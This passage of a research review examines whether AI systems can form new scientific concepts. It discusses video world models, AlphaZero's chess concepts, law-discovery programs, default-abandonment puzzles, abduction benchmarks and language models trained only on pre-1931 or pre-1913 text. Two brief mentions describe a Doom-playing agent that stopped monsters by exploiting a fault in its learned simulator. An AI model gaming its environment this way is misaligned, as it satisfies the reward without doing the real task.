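The clips were consistent with two rules, "balls keep their speed" and "balls move at speeds between 2.5 and 4". A physicist would prefer the first rule because she has seen many other kinds of motion. These models were trained on only one kind, so the experiment is better evidence of their assumptions than of what models can learn from video.

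The results also test Kimuya and colleagues' claim that models fail outside the convex hull of their training data. The collision results fit the claim, since models handled speeds missing from the training data when these were surrounded by familiar ones, and failed beyond them. But models trained only on very slow and very fast rolling balls also failed at the speeds in between, which are inside the hull. Distance from the nearest training examples seems to matter more than whether a case is inside the hull.

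The models were much better at combining familiar things. Kang and colleagues built each scene from a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as balls, bars and jars, which allows 70 combinations. When tested on new combinations, the largest model produced physically implausible clips for 67 per cent of scenes after training on six combinations, and for 10 per cent after training on 60. The number of training clips also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. In the grades used earlier, this is recombination, while predicting the rolling balls' motion required a rule.

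Commercial video models are much larger and are trained on far more varied footage. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Veo 3, given the prompt "a basketball bouncing downstairs", can produce a video that respects gravity and conserves momentum. But the prompt already says what the ball will do. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) objects more generally that an apple in such a video may fall only because the prompt said it would. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying opening frames and no description. A viewer also cannot check that momentum is conserved, because the ball exchanges momentum with the Earth at every bounce.

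Scoring by eye can penalise correct physics. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five laws it obeys. It states Newton's first law as the rule that objects do not move without external forces, which is closer to what Kepler believed than to Newton's law, and it counts floating as a violation of gravity. If a judge took these rules literally, an accurate video of a pen drifting across a freely falling elevator would lose both points, even though thinking about free fall led Einstein to the equivalence principle. A high score therefore shows that a video looks normal, which is of little use for an experiment about an abnormal situation.

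### What AlphaZero learned from exact rules

The best evidence for discovery inside a simulator comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its programmers supplied the rules, so its simulator matched real chess exactly. A trick that won in simulation would also win on a real board, unlike the Doom agent's way of stopping the monsters.

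*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be read from the trained network's internal activity. AlphaZero cannot have copied these concepts from people, which is strong evidence against the view that a neural network can only recombine the concepts in human data. The concepts were P-creative in Boden's sense, new to the system though not to the world.

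Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, preferring some and rejecting others. The researchers assumed that a concept explains the preference, and looked for a list of numbers v that scores the preferred line higher at every step t:

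$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in v keeps most of them at zero. A v made entirely of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin. The main layer the researchers studied has 16,384 numbers, so it is easy to find some v that separates a few lines of play. Most candidates could therefore be accidents, and the strength of the results depends heavily on how the researchers filtered them.

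They filtered in three stages:

1. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. They tested whether each concept was teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained on some of them and then tried others. It improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
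3. They tested whether each concept was novel. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and kept a concept only if the activity from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better.

In the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the teachability test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 18 in every 1,000. The teachability test is more convincing because it checks that a concept helps with new positions. The novelty test compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them and does not measure what grandmasters know. A concept found in AlphaZero's own play might also fit AlphaZero's games better simply because it came from them.

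Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each met three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage, so the preprint's percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
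| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move but chose another. The improvement is encouraging, but the later puzzles may have been easier, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more. The grandmasters also had no comparison like the student network's with random positions, so they may have learned something general about AlphaZero's style rather than the particular concepts.

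In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, planning to bring the bishop back to a safer square afterward. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the safer square. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already knew how to provoke a weakness like this. The possibly new part was that the pawn move made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. In another puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn near its own king, against the usual advice to keep the king safe.

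These ideas combine familiar concepts and add rules about when to ignore standard advice, but they do not need a new basic term. Schut and colleagues say the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them, and describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples rather than definitions.

The exact simulator let AlphaZero follow long lines of play without accumulating errors about the rules, and gave it unlimited games with reliable results. MuZero shows that programmers need not build the rules into the learned model, but it also trained on real games with correct results. Because the rules of chess never change, AlphaZero's success is good evidence that a system can discover new ideas within fixed rules, but little evidence about whether a system could replace them.

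### From simulated experience to a stated concept

A system also has to express what it has found. Norelli (2023), in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, built OLIVAW, a program that learned Othello from scratch and played well enough to face a former world champion but could not explain its play. He concluded that an artificial scientist must learn for itself what the language of its explanations means, because a language with meanings fixed in advance may be unable to express something new. Programs that extract laws from simulated data have mostly used languages that their designers fixed.

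Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark's AI Physicist (2019) watched objects move through simulated worlds in which different regions had different laws. The designers supplied the objects' coordinates at regular times, the assumption that recent positions determine the next one, and a preference for short descriptions. The program worked out where the regions were and found a rule for each. Where gravity is constant, for instance, an object's height y follows

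$$y_{t+1} = 2y_t - y_{t-1} - g\,\Delta t^2$$

An ordinary network might estimate the first two coefficients as 1.999 and −0.998. The AI Physicist could replace such values with 2 and −1, because whole numbers are shorter to write. It had no name for gravity, which appears in the rule only as a constant that a person has to recognise.

Zahavy credits this program with rediscovering conservation laws, but it actually recovered laws of motion. A later program, AI Poincaré, by Ziming Liu and Tegmark (2021), did look for conserved quantities. Its designers supplied the variables that describe a system's state, and the program measured how many dimensions the system's path fills. A frictionless pendulum has two such variables, angle and speed, but its path through them is a closed curve, which has one dimension. The difference, 2 − 1, means that one quantity, energy, is conserved. The program can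 count conserved quantities this way without identifying them, but finding their formulas takes a further search through operations that people choose.

AI-Newton, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2025, comes closer to forming concepts. Its designers supplied simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, as well as times, positions, basic geometry, and a formal language with operations such as arithmetic and differentiation. From these, the program defined quantities such as velocity and stored them for later experiments. It could also define an object's property by the result of a standard experiment, such as a ball's mass by how far the ball stretches a particular spring. From noisy data, it recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

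Mass is a new basic concept relative to a vocabulary of times and positions, and AI-Newton reused its concepts on other problems, as the standard set out earlier requires. But AI-Newton did not have to invent the idea that objects could have hidden numerical properties that experiments could measure, because its designers had supplied it. A version of BACON could do something similar around 1980, though AI-Newton took the idea much further. Given measurements of current for various batteries and wires, BACON assigned each wire a number that physicists would call its conductance.

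Language models might need less of this help, since they can write their own definitions and simulations. *NewtonBench* (2025) lets them experiment on simulated systems that obey altered versions of known physical laws. The best models of the time found many of the simpler laws, but did worse when the laws were more complex or the data contained even a little noise. The benchmark supplies the measurable quantities, so it mainly tests whether models can find a new rule relating quantities they are given.

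A harder test could use the colliding pucks described earlier, with hidden numbers that combine in an unphysical way. The system would choose which pucks collide without being told that they have hidden properties. The assessor could also provide two versions of the world, a learned simulator that the system can use without limit and an exact one that allows only a few experiments. If the system uses the exact simulator to check its most surprising results, it might notice when it has found a fault in the learned simulator, like the one the Doom agent found, rather than a law of the world.

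## Testing whether a model can abandon its usual answer

A system that notices something odd in a simulation may still explain it with a familiar idea, as astronomers did when they blamed an unseen planet for Mercury's orbit. Zahavy claims that language models are structurally unable to do anything bolder. In August 2026 Dai Shi, Xiaoyu Li and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato put part of this claim to the test in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. They divide the jump into four steps:

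1. Find the default answer, the completion a model gives when nothing in the task rules it out.
2. Add constraints that exclude the default, and see whether the model finds an answer that satisfies them.
3. Check whether that answer agrees with later observations.
4. See how one jump limits the next.

They define all four mathematically, but their experiments only measure the default and test the second step.

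### The smallest puzzle

A hypothetical machine has three stages. The first and last stages have one state each, and nobody has recorded which states the middle stage contains. One step takes the first state to a middle state p, and another takes every middle state to the last state. An operation t rearranges the middle states but leaves p in place, and applying t twice puts every state back.

The default is the simplest design that fits, with only p in the middle and an operation that does nothing. The researchers took it from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. Its two standard ways to fill such a gap are called the left and right Kan extensions. In a chain like this one, the left extension gives the middle stage one state for each state of the first stage, and the right extension gives it one for each state of the last stage.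 Here both give the middle stage a single state.

The puzzle then adds two requirements. The operation t must move something, and the middle stage may have at most three states. Suppose t moves x to a different state y. Doing t twice must bring x back, so t moves y to x. Neither of them can be p, because t leaves p alone. The middle stage therefore needs at least three states, and it may not have more, so every correct answer has one fixed state and two that change places:

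$$t(p) = p, \qquad t(x) = y, \qquad t(y) = x$$

The prompt accepts designs with up to four middle states. With n states there are n choices for p, and the number of ways to leave the others alone or swap them in pairs is 1, 1, 2 or 4 as n goes from 1 to 4. That makes

$$1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 4 = 25$$

possible designs. Three of them are correct, and these differ only in which name belongs to the fixed state. Someone guessing among the 25 would be right 12 per cent of the time.

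Larger puzzles string several hidden stages together, or use an operation that restores the original order only after three or more repetitions. In other puzzles, the two default answers, the Kan extensions, differ. For example, if the first stage has two states and the last has one, one default has two middle states and the other has one. The puzzle then requires that the two incoming states stay separate, that t move at least one state, and that there be at most four middle states. The answer has two states that t leaves fixed and two that it swaps.

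There are 259 puzzles, many of which repeat the structure of another puzzle with new made-up names. For each one, the researchers showed by computer search or by proof that exactly one answer is correct, apart from the choice of names, and that this answer is not a default.

### Checking that the model had a default

A language model's default answer may differ from a mathematician's, so Shi and colleagues gave each model the same puzzle in a separate conversation, without the requirements that ruled out a Kan extension. If a model usually gave that answer, they could treat it as the model's default.

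The test also includes a matched control, which keeps the puzzle but changes the requirements so that the default answer is correct. In the smallest case, the control requires only that the middle stage have at most one state. A model that fails the control may not understand the format, or it may always avoid the default.

Their definition of success combines these checks. A model must usually give the default when nothing excludes it, and it must pass the controls. Its constrained answers must also satisfy

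$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{default when unconstrained}) \;\ge\; \text{chance} + \varepsilon$$

where ε is a margin that the experimenter chooses beforehand. The paper leaves the thresholds open and does not declare which models passed, so readers have to judge from the counts.

The probability of guessing the answer at random is a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty, though it falls to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the largest puzzles. In one puzzle with two hidden stages, raising the number of states allowed in the prompt from four to five cuts this probability from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 13,000, but the correct answer and the reasoning that leads to it stay the same.

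### Results by model

The researchers tested four commercial models and ten open ones. The table gives results for nine of the fourteen on the chain puzzles:

| Model | Default when unconstrained | Controls passed | Correct under constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 of 36 | 18 of 18 | 100 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 of 36 | 18 of 18 | 98 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 35 of 36 | 18 of 18 | 95 per cent |
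| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 of 36 | 15 of 18 | 71 per cent |
| gpt-oss 20B | 56 of 72 | 35 of 36 | 97 per cent |
| Qwen3 32B | 55 of 72 | 36 of 36 | 97 per cent |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0 of 72 | 17 of 36 | 19 per cent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 72 | 36 of 36 | 1 per cent |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2 of 72 | 36 of 36 | 0 per cent |

The results are clearest for the first three models. On the main version of the chain puzzles, they gave the default answer in 106 of 108 unconstrained answers. With the constraints in place, they answered correctly in 159 of 162, and they passed all 54 controls. These models can clearly abandon their usual answer when the task rules it out and find the right replacement.

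The paper's headline figure, a single default answer among 13,300 constrained answers from all fourteen models, is less informative because only 7,135 of those answers (54 per cent) were correct. Another 3,571 were unusable, nearly all because the model ran out of space before finishing, and 2,588 broke one of the puzzle's rules.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answer without first reasoning in writing, account for most of the broken rules. They rarely gave the default on the chain puzzles even when nothing excluded it, so those puzzles cannot show whether they abandoned it. On the puzzles with unequal ends, they gave a default in 258 and 299 of 420 unconstrained answers, respectively. With the constraints in place, they abandoned it almost every time but were right in only 6 and 4 of 560 answers. A hasty answer can go wrong by making two states change places, which meets the requirement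 to move something but also moves p.

Much smaller models that reason before answering, including gpt-oss 20B, did far better. Working through the consequences first probably helps, though these models also differ in their training. Raising the limit on answer length from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens for four open models doubled their correct answers from 177 to 353 out of 432. A low score on this test can therefore mean that a model needed more tokens than it was allowed.

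The researchers also measured how probable each open model found the text of the two answers when nothing in the prompt excluded the default. The default's text was more probable in 174 of 180 comparisons, typically by a factor of about 2.7 million, partly because it is shorter. Yet several of these models usually gave the other answer once the prompt included the constraints. A completion can be extremely improbable in one context and almost certain in another, so a low probability on an ordinary prompt does not show that a model cannot produce an idea.

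### What a correct answer requires

"Abandon" overstates what these models did, because every question began a new conversation. No model gave its usual answer and then revised it after an objection. Answering differently when a separate question adds a requirement does not show that a model has given up its usual answer.

The prompt also comes close to ruling out the default directly, since one of its requirements is that the operation is not the "do-nothing map". Einstein was not told in advance that gravity must bend light. A harder version would exclude the default only through a consequence that the model has to work out, and Shi and colleagues list this comparison among the experiments still to do. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of everyday defaults, includes both more and less direct versions. A model is told that heavy blocks are normally on the table and that block A is heavy. In some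 versions it is also told that the default conclusion is false, and in others only that block A is an exception to the rule.

A model can also abandon too much. Someone who sees a penguin could explain why it stays on the ground by deciding that birds do not fly, but then she would be wrong about sparrows. *DeFAb* (2026) tests whether models can produce a hypothesis that overrides a default without disturbing unrelated expectations. According to Shi and colleagues, leading models do far worse on it than a rule-based program. A new physical theory must likewise keep the old theory's successes. Models may therefore get near-perfect scores on the machine puzzles partly because those puzzles have few other expectations to protect.

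Shi and colleagues are careful not to overstate what a pass means. They supply the constraints, which a scientist would have to work out from an anomaly, and they specify that the answer must be a set of states and some tables. They also leave out what starts the search and how to judge an answer when nobody yet knows whether it is correct. An ordinary program can certify each of the smaller chain puzzles in about two seconds by listing every design. The researchers accept this because they are testing whether a model with a particular default can choose differently.

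By the grades used in this report, a correct answer needs no new concept. The prompt already includes states, maps and swaps, and any model trained on some algebra has learned about operations that undo themselves. The model does have to add two states that appear in none of the observations, but it can describe them with existing concepts, much as astronomers added Neptune and described it entirely in Newton's terms.

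### Later observations and later commitments

The two untested steps would be closer to scientific practice. If the smallest puzzle allows four middle states instead of three, a correct answer can have either one fixed state and a swapped pair, or two fixed states and a swapped pair. A later observation can distinguish them. If a new input also arrives at a state that t leaves alone, but leads to a different output from p, there must be two fixed states. The bending of starlight, measured in 1919, distinguished Newton's gravity from general relativity in much the same way, after physicists had written down both theories.

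In the fourth step, the model's answer becomes part of the data for a new puzzle. Suppose this puzzle adds a stage that must contain one state for each fixed state in the middle, and allows that stage only one state. A model that chose the answer with one fixed state can continue, but a model that chose the answer with two would have to go back and revise it, even though it was correct at the time and the model has since relied on it. This would be a much better test of whether a model can abandon an answer, but nobody has yet run it on these puzzles.

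### Simple explanations in an invented world

*Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, divides abduction into generating hypotheses and selecting among them, and finds that existing benchmarks do not distinguish well enough between the two. Shi and colleagues say that their test measures selection. A further problem for tests of generation is an argument by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues, reported by Balani and Panda, that language models have only an "abductive appearance". The training text is full of explanations, so a model can produce a plausible one without having noticed anything surprising or worked out what would account for it.

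One way to reduce this problem is to test the model on an invented world. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) built a benchmark called InAbHyD from hierarchies of made-up categories. A program generates a hierarchy, hides some of its facts and gives the model observations that follow from the hidden facts. The model must propose hypotheses that explain the observations.

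In one example, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The best hypothesis is that dalpists are rainy. A model could instead output three hypotheses, that rompuses are rainy, that sarpers are rainy and that Jerry is rainy. Together these explain every observation, so the answer counts towards what Sun and Saparov call weak accuracy. Strong accuracy requires the simplest explanation, which is the fact the program hid.

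They also score quality. Let n(h) be the number of times the proofs of the observations use hypothesis h. For a set of hypotheses H that explains everything, compared with the hidden set H*, the quality is

$$q(H) = \frac{\text{average of } n(h) \text{ over } H}{\text{average of } n(h) \text{ over } H^*}$$

"Dalpists are rainy" explains all three observations, so its average is 3. Each of the three narrower hypotheses explains one, so their average is 1 and their quality is one third.

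With a tree of one level and a single hidden fact, every model scored above 80 per cent. With several hidden facts, going from one level to two cut accuracy from above 80 to below 50 per cent for every model in the main comparison except GPT-4o, even though the task was only slightly larger, with the average number of hidden facts rising from 3.0 to 3.5 and the number of stated facts from 9 to 14. The newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B, but they too found valid explanations more often than the simplest one.

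The models' errors were often basic. Some reversed a relation, as if "all cats are mammals" meant "all mammals are cats", and others repeated an observation as its own explanation. On taller trees, eight worked examples from trees of the same height helped somewhat, but examples from the simplest trees helped little. The models may therefore have been learning how to search the kind of tree in the examples rather than a general habit of looking for simple explanations.

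Sun and Saparov conclude that models produce less parsimonious hypotheses than humans do, but the people in their study only chose the best of three given hypotheses. They did not have to come up with one from the 47 facts of a typical four-level puzzle, which most people would probably find easier if they drew the tree first.

A program could pass InAbHyD without forming any concept. The dalpist example has four categories, three people and one property, so there are only 28 permitted hypotheses (4 about which category has the property, 12 about which person belongs to which category and 12 about which category includes which). The program could try them all and keep the smallest set that works. The prompt already contains every term the program needs, so a correct answer is at most a new rule stated in those terms.

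A model that looked for the smallest answer satisfying everything in the prompt would do well on both tests without needing to question the prompt. The tests seem to reward opposite behavior, because the simplest answer is right in InAbHyD and wrong in the machine puzzles. Shi and colleagues say that this is by design. But three states is also the fewest that the machine's requirements permit.

### Research problems with the solutions removed

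Invented worlds are far from real science. *AInstein*, a 2025 conference abstract by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, describes a test in which models would have to work out the ideas behind landmark discoveries again, from puzzles written without the technical vocabulary of the field. The abstract gives no results.

The full version of *AInstein* (2025) removes the solutions instead. A language model rewrote the summaries of 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, so that each described only the problem. Other models then proposed solutions and revised them until critic models accepted them. The best system, built on gpt-oss-120b, produced a feasible and complete proposal for over 70 per cent of the problems, according to a model acting as judge. At most 19 per cent of its proposals matched the published solution.

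Mishra and colleagues take this gap as evidence of genuine problem-solving rather than recall. The evidence is weak, because a model can recall a method from some other paper. In one of their examples, the published solution borrowed ideas from neuroscience, and both models proposed well-established statistical methods, which count as different from the published solution even though they are not new.

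The success rate also depends on the judge. When a Qwen model replaced gpt-oss-120b as judge, the best system's success rate rose from 74 to 84 per cent, and a system built on the same Qwen model rose from 44 to 67 per cent. Twenty human experts gave the proposals some independent support in a blind comparison with published solutions. In 73.5 per cent of the comparisons where they had a preference, they thought the model's proposal was more likely to solve the problem. But the experts often disagreed with one another, and nobody tried the proposals out.

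Both models failed to find the published solution to the problem of speeding up an AI agent that has to take its steps in order. That solution came from processor design, where a chip guesses which instruction will come next and starts on it early. The models instead suggested storing earlier results and running the code more efficiently. Mishra and colleagues conclude that models work well within a familiar field but fail when they have to carry an idea from one field to another. They support this mainly with a few such examples and do not report how often models fail this way. If they are right, the models failed at what Boden would call combinational creativity, which is well short of forming a new framework.

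Testing whether a model can form a new basic concept requires problems that cannot be solved without one, and few conference papers contain such problems. Landmark discoveries are better sources, but a model will still know about them from training even if the problem omits their vocabulary. A model that has read about the equivalence principle may recognise it in a story about a sealed box and two falling objects. The puzzle's writer also knows the answer and will tend to include only the facts that matter. A puzzle version of Kepler's third law would mention distances and periods but leave out the five regular solids that occupied him for years.

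## Testing models trained only on texts from before a discovery

An experimenter can keep a model from recognising a famous discovery by using one that has never read about it. A historical model is a language model trained only on texts written before a chosen date, and the experimenter can ask it to make a discovery that people made soon after that date.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis brought this idea to a wide audience at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he proposed training an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could invent general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as adding, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with the full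 range of human mental abilities.

NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that the test defines superintelligence, not AGI, because Einstein was a rare exception and a machine that matched him would be far beyond ordinary human intelligence. This is a fair complaint about the label. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find general relativity, so a system could fail the test and still be as capable as most of them. A pass would still be evidence that a machine can form a new framework, whatever people called it. But the objection is a good reason to start with lesser discoveries, where a failure would be more informative.

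Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues set out a fuller procedure in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure.
2. An expert committee picks a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that preceded it.
3. The testers explain which problems scientists of the time had not solved.
4. Experts act as research assistants, and supply the results of any experiment that was possible in the period. If the system wants one that wasn't, it may design another approach, and the experts have to see that someone carries it out.
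5. The run ends when the system claims success, asserts a wrong answer or gives up. The experts then compare its answer with the historical discovery.

Choosing the breakthrough after the developers submit their system improves on Hassabis's version. Developers who know the target is general relativity could keep adjusting the training until the system produced something like it, without adding a forbidden text.

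The rule for ending a run is too strict, though. Einstein would have failed in 1913, when he and Grossmann published the wrong field equations. The criterion for success, a solution "formally equivalent to, or superseding" the historical one, may also be too loose for some discoveries. By the middle of 1905, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the equations that special relativity uses to relate the measurements of observers in relative motion, but both men kept the ether. A system that reached their theory would have the right formulas but still assume an ether, and the grades used in this report depend on whether it drops that assumption, as Einstein did.

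### Choosing the date and the texts

The 1911 cutoff is too late to test Einstein's jump. He published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review and his first calculation of the bending of starlight in 1911, so a model trained on everything written up to then would have read the step that Zahavy thinks language models cannot take. It would still have to find curved spacetime and the field equations, which is a very hard but different task. A test of the jump itself would need texts that end before December 1907.

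A difference of months in the training cutoff can matter for other targets too. For his project Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained a historical model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) lists this model as GPT-1900 and describes its texts as "pre-1900" in one place and as running up to 1900 in another. Planck presented his derivation of the energy units in December 1900, so anyone using that derivation as the target would need to know which description is right.

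The historical models with billions of weights have been trained mostly on English, whereas Einstein wrote in German. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 per cent of these come from books in Harvard's library, 0.13 per cent come from Royal Society papers, and most of the text dates from the nineteenth century. The training text for a model like this contains far more sermons and novels than recent physics, and gives it much less information about the problems of 1913 than a working physicist had. If the model fails to find a new theory of gravity, the reason may be that its training text didn't include those problems.

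The texts should also keep the period's mistakes. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that seemed to contradict special relativity. Einstein did not give up the theory, and later experiments supported him. Deciding which results to distrust was part of the difficulty physicists faced, so removing Kaufmann's results because they were wrong would make the test easier than the original problem.

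### How later knowledge gets in

Modern text can enter the training data when an old book has a modern introduction or a catalogue gives a book the wrong date. Libraries also stamp their books and add notes about donors. Luo and colleagues removed such material, along with web addresses and other traces of digitisation, but consider it hard to remove everything. They mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". The phrase contains no physics, but it shows that modern text had passed the filters.

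Software that converts scanned pages to text can introduce either errors or modern facts into the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, all of which software had to read from images of printed pages. In controlled experiments, models trained on the output of conventional software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer software based on vision-language models makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using historical models to study the human mind, the talkie team avoided the newer software for that reason and used conventional software.

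*Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?*, a secondary account of talkie by Machine Heart, puts the number of tokens at 2.6 trillion, ten times the figure in the team's own report. The question in its title is also a poor test for this model, because Einstein had published both theories of relativity long before 1931 and newspapers had covered them at length. Levine and colleagues suggest more suitable targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

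Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions. For talkie, Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge pairs of answers, then trained talkie on conversations with another Claude model. They concede that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to the period, and an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists after such training. This is a risk for an Einstein test because the judge has been trained on modern physics. Each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, but twenty well-chosen comparisons could in principle single out one statement in a million. A judge that scores only how well answers follow instructions is unlikely to select for a particular statement by design, but it might still favour answers that agree with modern physics.

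Luo and colleagues make it difficult for later concepts to enter through the answers in their training examples. Each answer may contain only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked them. The researchers then trained the historical model to write questions itself, which gave them another 287,860 examples. A modern model still filtered the results, so it could influence which answers were kept.

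### Auditing a model for leaks

Both teams measured how surprising a model finds later events, Levine and colleagues to study how well it anticipates the future, and Luo and colleagues to check whether it respects its cutoff date. They give it a short description and calculate

$$\text{surprise in bits per byte} = \frac{-\ln p(\text{description})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the description. Dividing by the length allows a comparison between long and short descriptions. For a description of 100 bytes, a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte adds 20 bits, which makes the text about a million times less probable.

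Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Its average surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This gives no evidence that Talkie could predict the events of the 1950s, since successful prediction should lower surprise. Luo and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia. Surprise rose for events after the historical models' cutoff dates but stayed comparatively flat for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on text about all the events.

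This is decent evidence that most later knowledge is missing. But part of the rise in surprise may come from new names and words, since even a model that had predicted the general course of events would assign them low probability. An average can also hide a single important leak. Suppose a model's surprise averages 1.5 bits per byte on 200 events from one decade. If its training texts describe just one of those events, and its surprise on that event drops to 0.5, the average falls by only 0.005. A single leaked paragraph could make an Einstein test worthless, and this kind of audit would probably not find it.

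Direct questions reveal more. Luo and colleagues ask models to explain an event and give its year, using 1,744 events that a modern model had identified correctly. A right answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text leaked into the training data, though the model may have guessed from the event's description.

Levine and colleagues report that when talkie was asked who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal, with some of the dates wrong. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a model might have inferred his name from earlier text, but not the titles of the laws. The 13-billion-weight version also gave some accurate details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Text containing this later information had got past a filter that searched for anachronistic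 word sequences.

Turing's paper appeared nine years before the United Nations was founded, so a version of talkie that can describe the UN could also have been trained on texts about computers. Before using it to test Turing's idea, an assessor would have to search the training texts for early descriptions of computing machines and ask the model for details nobody could infer, such as the names of particular computers. These checks would have to be repeated for every target, because a footnote on the eclipse of 1919 would invalidate a test about gravity even though general knowledge that a war took place would not.

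### How much a small model can show

A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For Hla's model, assuming one pass through the texts, this gives

$$6 \times (3.3 \times 10^9) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \approx 4.4 \times 10^{20}$$

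The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 46,000 times as many. Luo and colleagues compared several historical models on multiple-choice school science questions from a benchmark that is also called ARC but is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Weights | Training operations, estimated | GPT-4's operations as a multiple | Easier questions | Harder questions |
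|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 46,000 | 36.7 per cent | 23.9 per cent |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 3,300 | 43.3 per cent | 27.9 per cent |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 990 | 55.8 per cent | 35.6 per cent |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. A model that cannot answer science questions for twelve-year-olds will not derive relativity, and its failure to do so is almost no evidence about what a large model could do. If it does produce a striking sentence about light or gravity, chance and the prompt are the first explanations to consider.

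The low scores have several causes. Some of the questions assume knowledge that nobody had at the time. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and number of training operations, but trained it on text from the web. The twin did better on average, though the two were similar on basic language and numeracy, and removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the gap. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-4B, a modern model barely larger than Hla's, scored 77.4 per cent on the easier science questions and 51.6 per cent on the harder ones, so a small model can do much better with more and cleaner text.

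Old text is limited, however. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931. Under a common guideline of 20 tokens per weight, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion weights, and training it would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹², or 3 × 10²³, operations. Training GPT-4 took 67 times as many. There is less text for a cutoff of 1907 or 1911, and repeating the texts helps only up to a point.

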